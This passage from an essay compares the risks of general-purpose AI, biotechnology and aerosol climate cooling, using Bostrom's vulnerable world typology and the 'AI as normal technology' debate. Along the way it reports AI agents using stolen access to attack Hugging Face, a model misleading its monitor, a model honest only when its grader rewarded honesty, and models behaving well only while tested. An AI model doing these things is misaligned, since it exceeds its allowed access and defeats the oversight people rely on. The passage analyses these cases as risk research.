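| Ease of copying | Very easy for a finished model | Organisms copy themselves | Hard |
| Commercial pressure | Very strong | Strong for medicines, absent for mirror life | Weak but growing |
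| Feasibility of abstaining | Low, except for particular abilities | High for a few kinds of research | High until cooling starts |
| Use for defence against itself | Good in computer security, doubtful elsewhere | Good but slow | Poor |
| Maturity of the science | Low | High for known organisms, low for new ones | High for the basic physics, low for regional effects |

Goal-directed behaviour is the only feature that clearly separates AI from both other fields. In several other rows, aerosol cooling is the exception because it has one main use, only a few states could copy it, and using more of it would not protect anyone from its harms.

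### How far the shared features are shared

All three fields offer large benefits, but they differ in whether people can have the benefits without the danger. In biotechnology they mostly can, because medicine would lose little if nobody ever made mirror bacteria. With aerosol cooling, the benefit and the danger come from the same particles, so a programme small enough to stop safely would cool the planet very little. AI is closer to aerosol cooling. The persistence that lets an agent work on a hard problem for days, trying one approach after another, makes it useful to a software company and also makes it hard to contain.

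Only aerosols are certain to spread worldwide, since most organisms and AI agents never spread at all. The three risks also give the rest of the world very different amounts of time to react. OpenAI's agents went from exchanging messages to attacking Hugging Face within days. An epidemic takes weeks or months to cross the world, and unauthorised flights to release aerosols would probably cause a diplomatic crisis before anyone could measure the cooling.

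The number of actors able to affect everyone matters even if all of them mean well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls this problem the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose that n actors decide independently whether to take a harmful step, and each has a probability p of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

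If ten states could cool the planet and each had a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to do so, the chance that at least one would is about 40 percent. If a thousand laboratories could make a dangerous organism and each had only a 0.5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to do so, the chance that at least one would is about 99 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a technology that many people can use is dangerous even when nearly all of them are careful. This calculation overstates the danger from aerosol cooling, because other governments could see the flights and try to stop them. It fits a released organism or a published AI model better, because neither can be recalled.

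AI currently allows more trial and error than the other two fields. Developers can run thousands of tests a day, whereas no short experiment can show the effects of cooling the planet for fifty years.

Of the shared features, lock-in differs most across the three fields, because only AI that had escaped human control would itself work against the people trying to undo the lock-in.

### Where AI really differs

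Bacteria also get around barriers when they evolve resistance to antibiotics, but evolution involves no planning, whereas the AI agents of 2026 planned ahead.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the absence of a weapon from nature is weak evidence that nobody could design it. Even over billions of years, chance explores only a tiny part of what is physically possible, whereas someone who understands a subject can search directly for dangerous possibilities. A capable AI would speed up this search, whether it was directed by a person or pursuing a goal of its own. So far, though, the goals that AI agents have pursued against their developers' wishes have been narrow, such as passing a test.

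Biotechnology, like AI, is general-purpose, since the same tools can alter a crop or a virus. But regulators approve its products one at a time, and a drug company can test a medicine on the disease it treats. An AI developer sells a single model that drafts contracts, designs proteins and finds flaws in software. Training that improves one of these skills often improves the others, so a developer may not know which dangerous abilities it has added until someone tests for them.

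Easy copying is less distinctive, because organisms copy themselves without anyone's help. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The weapons need rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread cheaply once their weights are public. Viruses and the people they infect vary, so some people escape, but copies of an AI model are exact and all have the same flaws. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn about this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare a world that relies on a few models to the 2000s, when harmful programs spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

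Commercial pressure sometimes favours safety. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Waymo combined a cautious approach with the best safety results and became the market leader. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind, partly because regulators revoked its licence, and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Safety helped Waymo compete because people could trace a crash to the company responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where harm is hard to trace and companies have arguably neglected safety. Harm from AI is easy to trace in some uses and hard to trace in others. The market offers no protection after an existential catastrophe, because there may be no customers left to punish the company responsible.

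All three fields can also provide some defence against the dangers they create. Biotechnology produces vaccines, and AI finds software flaws that defenders can repair. Software companies have deeper access to their own programs than attackers do. AI defences can be faster than vaccines, because a company can update millions of machines within days, while a vaccine has to pass trials and be administered. But AI defences have a weakness that vaccines lack, because a model can mislead the AI that monitors it, as in the Mythos 5 case. In climate intervention, more aerosols could replace those lost from a failed programme, but they could not reverse a drought that the cooling had caused.

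Of the three fields, AI has the least mature science. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's performance will improve with more data and computing power, and Makrehchi treats this as a sign that AI is still developing in an orderly way. But developers can't tell from those predictions whether the resulting model will break into another company's servers. AI also changes so fast that evidence is soon out of date, as happened with the results of the laboratory trial with novices.

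### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom sorts dangerous technologies by how they would cause catastrophe instead of by field. He starts by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

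The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

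Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall in global economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis therefore covers many catastrophes that humanity would survive, although Bostrom notes that one could define a stricter version for existential risk. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but does not claim that it is true.

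The hypothesis distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type 1:** A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction make devastation extremely likely. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery.
- **Type 2a:** Powerful actors are able to devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so. An example would be a cold war in which whichever side struck first would escape serious retaliation.
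- **Type 2b:** A great many actors have incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastation. Bostrom's example is a planet that warms several times as much as Earth for the same emissions.
- **Type 0:** A technology carries a hidden risk, so that people devastate civilisation by accident when they start to use it. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet.

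Type 1 depends on both how easy a technology is to use and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

Types 0 and 2a can look alike, because in both people may cause a disaster that nobody wanted. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere. They were right, but a calculation for a 1954 test predicted a yield of 6 megatons, and the bomb produced 15. Suppose the 1945 scientists had found a 1 percent chance of ending life on Earth and had needed ten more years to rule it out. Bostrom thinks they might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would build the bomb first. That would be type 2a, because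 rivalry drove the decision. A disaster is type 0 only if people would have gone ahead even if they had all cooperated, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

### Where the three fields fall

Bostrom uses biotechnology as his main real-world example of type 1 and places a race to build superintelligence in type 2a. He also includes biological weapons among the possible sources of type 2a. He mentions geoengineering without assigning it a type, but the definitions can apply to it too.

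| Type | General-purpose AI | Biotechnology | Aerosol cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models that give many people the means of mass harm | A deadly pathogen that small groups can make | Only if individuals could alter the climate cheaply |
| 2a | A race in which developers launch unsafe systems | States that compete in biological weapons | A state that benefits from cooling and leaves others with the risk |
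| 2b | Small decisions to rely on AI that add up to a loss of human control | No clear case | None, though climate change itself belongs here |
| 0 | A system that everyone wrongly believes is safe | Mirror bacteria, if nobody had noticed the danger | An agreed programme with a disastrous unforeseen effect |

AI plausibly fits every row because it is a general technology. A case where a developer releases a system that may be unsafe because a rival might release a worse one belongs in type 2a. If all developers cooperated, took their time and were still wrong, the disaster would belong in type 0. Agreements between companies would help in the first case but not the second.

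Mirror bacteria show that a danger can change type as people learn about it. Before the 2024 warning, scientists who hoped to make them might have caused a type 0 disaster. Making them now for national advantage would be a type 2a danger. Nielsen adds that whether a simple, ruinous technology exists depends on the state of the world as well as the laws of physics. For example, how dangerous a new microbe is depends on what existing immune systems can recognise.

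The incentives to use aerosol cooling fit type 2a, but the harm usually would not be severe enough, because aerosol cooling probably could not kill 15 percent of humanity without another disaster. It could also protect against type 2b. Bostrom suggests that for warming to threaten civilisation, it may also be necessary to assume that geoengineering would not work. A state that used aerosols to escape severe warming might therefore reduce a type 2b danger but create a smaller type 2a or type 0 danger.

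The typology's four types all describe how people come to use a dangerous technology, but none describes what the technology does afterwards. A race that ended in one terrible accident would have the same type as a race that ended in permanent AI rule. Grouping by type therefore hides the feature that most clearly separates AI from biotechnology and aerosol cooling.

### What each type would take to prevent

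Bostrom's typology is useful mainly because different types suggest different remedies. In type 2a, a few states or companies make the important decisions, so changing the minds of even some of them could help a great deal. Aerosol cooling and a race between leading AI developers both belong to this type.

Persuasion would reduce type 1 risk much less. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether a future technology would let one such person cause devastation or would require thousands. Suppose the number required is equally likely to fall in any of several tenfold ranges below the number of such people today. Halving today's number covers only 0.3 of one range on a logarithmic scale (log₁₀ 2), so the risk falls by 10 percent if there are three ranges and by 5 percent if there are six.

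For type 2b, Bostrom asks how much people would have to gain before half of them would do something that helped to destroy civilisation. He guesses that less than 1 percent of their yearly income might be enough. If people became twice as unselfish, the figure might rise to 2 percent, but any technology that offered more than that would still tempt too many of them. Many workers could gain more than 2 percent from AI, so if relying on it gradually caused humanity to lose control, individual restraint would probably not prevent that.

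Bostrom concludes that only two changes would protect against most vulnerabilities. One is policing that can stop almost any individual or small group, which type 1 vulnerabilities require. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate, which type 2a vulnerabilities require. In one deliberately Orwellian scenario, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers respond to suspicious acts. Bostrom calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of the world's output.

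Such a system could itself lead to an existential catastrophe, because people might never be able to organise a revolt against a tyrant who controlled it. Bostrom acknowledges this danger but does not say whether the protection would be worth it. The proposal is also poorly suited to type 0, because the people causing the disaster would be doing something everyone approved of.

The more modest proposals are easier to support. Bostrom suggests slowing the development of dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for laboratories, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. Researchers could also avoid any form of geoengineering that would let individuals drastically change the climate.

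Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely to discover something that makes the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governments stay as weak as they are now. He thinks many disagreements about both AI and biosecurity stem from different beliefs about which of these worlds we live in. Someone who believes in a friendly world will see little reason to treat AI differently from earlier inventions.

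### The objection that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as an exceptional danger. They compare it to electricity, which took decades to transform society as people redesigned factories and learned new skills. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" does not mean harmless or predictable. Their main claim is that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it. This leaves many opportunities to intervene between a new ability and its effects.

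Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, but they distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world. Many people who fear a loss of control assume that very capable systems will inevitably gain power, and try to ensure that those systems share human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit the power that people give to AI. For example, an agent might have access only to the files its task requires, and an automatic cut-off could stop it if it behaved strangely.

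Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk. They think research might show that the risk is zero. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but the true chance was always close to 0 or 100 percent, and further observations settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast misalignment with nuclear war, where more observation would not remove much of the uncertainty.

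Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that AI has no equivalent, because its core techniques are well known and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Controls would have to become stricter as training became cheaper, and they could fail completely after a single leak or technical breakthrough. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, comparing AI with weapons and deadly pathogens encourages the wrong policies.

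Kapoor and Narayanan therefore prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. When harmful programs began to spread across the internet, companies improved their software and paid people to report flaws, and governments did not ban computers. Automated tools later became far better at finding flaws than any unaided person, and defenders used them too. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

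Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked whether AI was normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). According to their reply, Thompson agreed that AI was affecting employment slowly, but thought its dangers were different because new abilities can surprise even the developers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that although businesses adopt technology slowly, an attacker does not have to wait for them.

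### How well the objection stands up

The attack on Hugging Face weakens the claim that risks arise only at deployment, because it happened during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an agent with a route to the internet is in effect already deployed, and that ordinary isolation would have stopped the attack. That is fair, but it means that oversight has to begin while developers are still building and testing their systems.

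Narayanan and Kapoor also expected that companies would discover a badly behaved system in minor tasks before they trusted it with important ones. For example, a company would soon stop using a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly. This works for systems that misbehave openly, but less well for a model like the late version of o3, which was usually honest only when it believed its grader rewarded honesty. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, and AI can help detect it, but no developer has solved it yet.

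They also predicted that agents trained to maximise one score over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were both ineffective and dangerous.

Resilience works well for harms that people can recover from, which include most harms from AI. It is less useful for existential risks, which by definition allow no recovery. That is why the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria wanted to stop anyone from making them. If a permanent loss of control over AI is possible, it would also need to be prevented. The boundary between resilience and prevention is also not always clear. Kapoor and Narayanan count DNA screening as resilience, but it works by keeping dangerous material from people who should not have it.

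Kapoor and Narayanan's best argument against restricting AI is that if open models are only months behind, limiting a few leading companies gains only those months. But those months may be valuable if defenders use them, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say of modest measures such as testing before release. They add that the US government has been slow to fund resilience, which makes it more tempting to restrict companies, since that requires fewer people to cooperate.

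In 2025 their guide argued that even AI able to improve itself would not become superintelligent, because the main limits on its power lay outside the system. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still thought the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. He said people should take that possibility seriously. The objection is therefore strongest for AI that resembles today's systems, and does not rule out a very different kind later.

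### The objection that AI is unlike any tool

Other critics of the grouping think it understates the danger. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong", although its author thinks some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) writes that many people who worry about AI expect it to do most of the work of building better AI within a few years. They expect this to produce systems far more capable than any person at virtually every mental task, and they think these systems will transform the world very soon afterwards, rather than over decades as electricity and the internet did.

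On this view, the lessons of biology and climate policy are misleading because neither field has had to deal with an opponent that can think. This difference also affects what people can learn from a good safety record. If a dangerous event has the same chance of occurring in each of n independent trials and never occurs, researchers can be 95 percent confident that its chance is below about 3/n, or 0.3 percent after a thousand trials. The calculation is reasonable for bacteria, which behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. It no longer holds for a model that recognises a test, because the model may behave well in all thousand trials and differently afterwards. The long record of safe experiments that reassured biologists after 1975 is therefore a poor guide to how much testing AI would need.

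Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, replies that talk of rogue minds escaping human oversight does damage of its own, because it distorts how people understand computer systems and misdirects public concern and the law. This is partly right, since a story about an escaping mind can make people forget that a company chose to run the system and connect it to a network. But the danger does not depend on whether an agent has a mind, because OpenAI's agents found and used stolen access regardless of what we call the process that led them to do it.

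The objection also goes too far in rejecting every lesson from the other fields, because many of those lessons are about people and would apply even if AI were unlike any earlier technology. Companies that fear a rival cut corners, voluntary promises are hard to check, and governments would rather leave the burden of providing a shared benefit to others. The people who build AI respond to these pressures much as biologists and heads of state do. A treaty can still work by controlling chips and inspecting developers, as long as the developers control their AI systems.

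Employees who might betray their organisation are also a better precedent for a clever opponent than viruses or aerosols. Banks and intelligence agencies have long guarded against them by limiting what each person can see, requiring two people to approve important actions and looking for unusual behaviour. The same measures can make an AI agent safer, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend some of them. The comparison is imperfect because an AI agent, unlike a dishonest employee, could make a thousand copies of itself or read every file in an afternoon. It would fail altogether if AI could outthink everyone responsible for guarding it.

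The two objections differ mainly on whether that is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI, and that tools have always made people more powerful. They predict that AI will not be much better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Their critics think a sufficiently capable system would leave people with little to contribute, as chess programs already do. Success in mathematics does not settle this, because taking power, unlike proving a theorem, would require AI to deal with people who resist.

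Makrehchi proposes several ways to tell whether AI is still following the pattern of earlier technologies. One is whether computing power, energy and data still limit it. They do, since the leading systems need enormous clusters of chips. Another is whether audits and incident reports reduce harm faster than new systems create it. The evidence is mixed, since OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing but improved its monitoring afterwards. Makrehchi would also see a sign of a break from the pattern if AI systems began to substantially improve their own training without human oversight. Outsiders would have trouble seeing this because it would begin inside the companies' laboratories.
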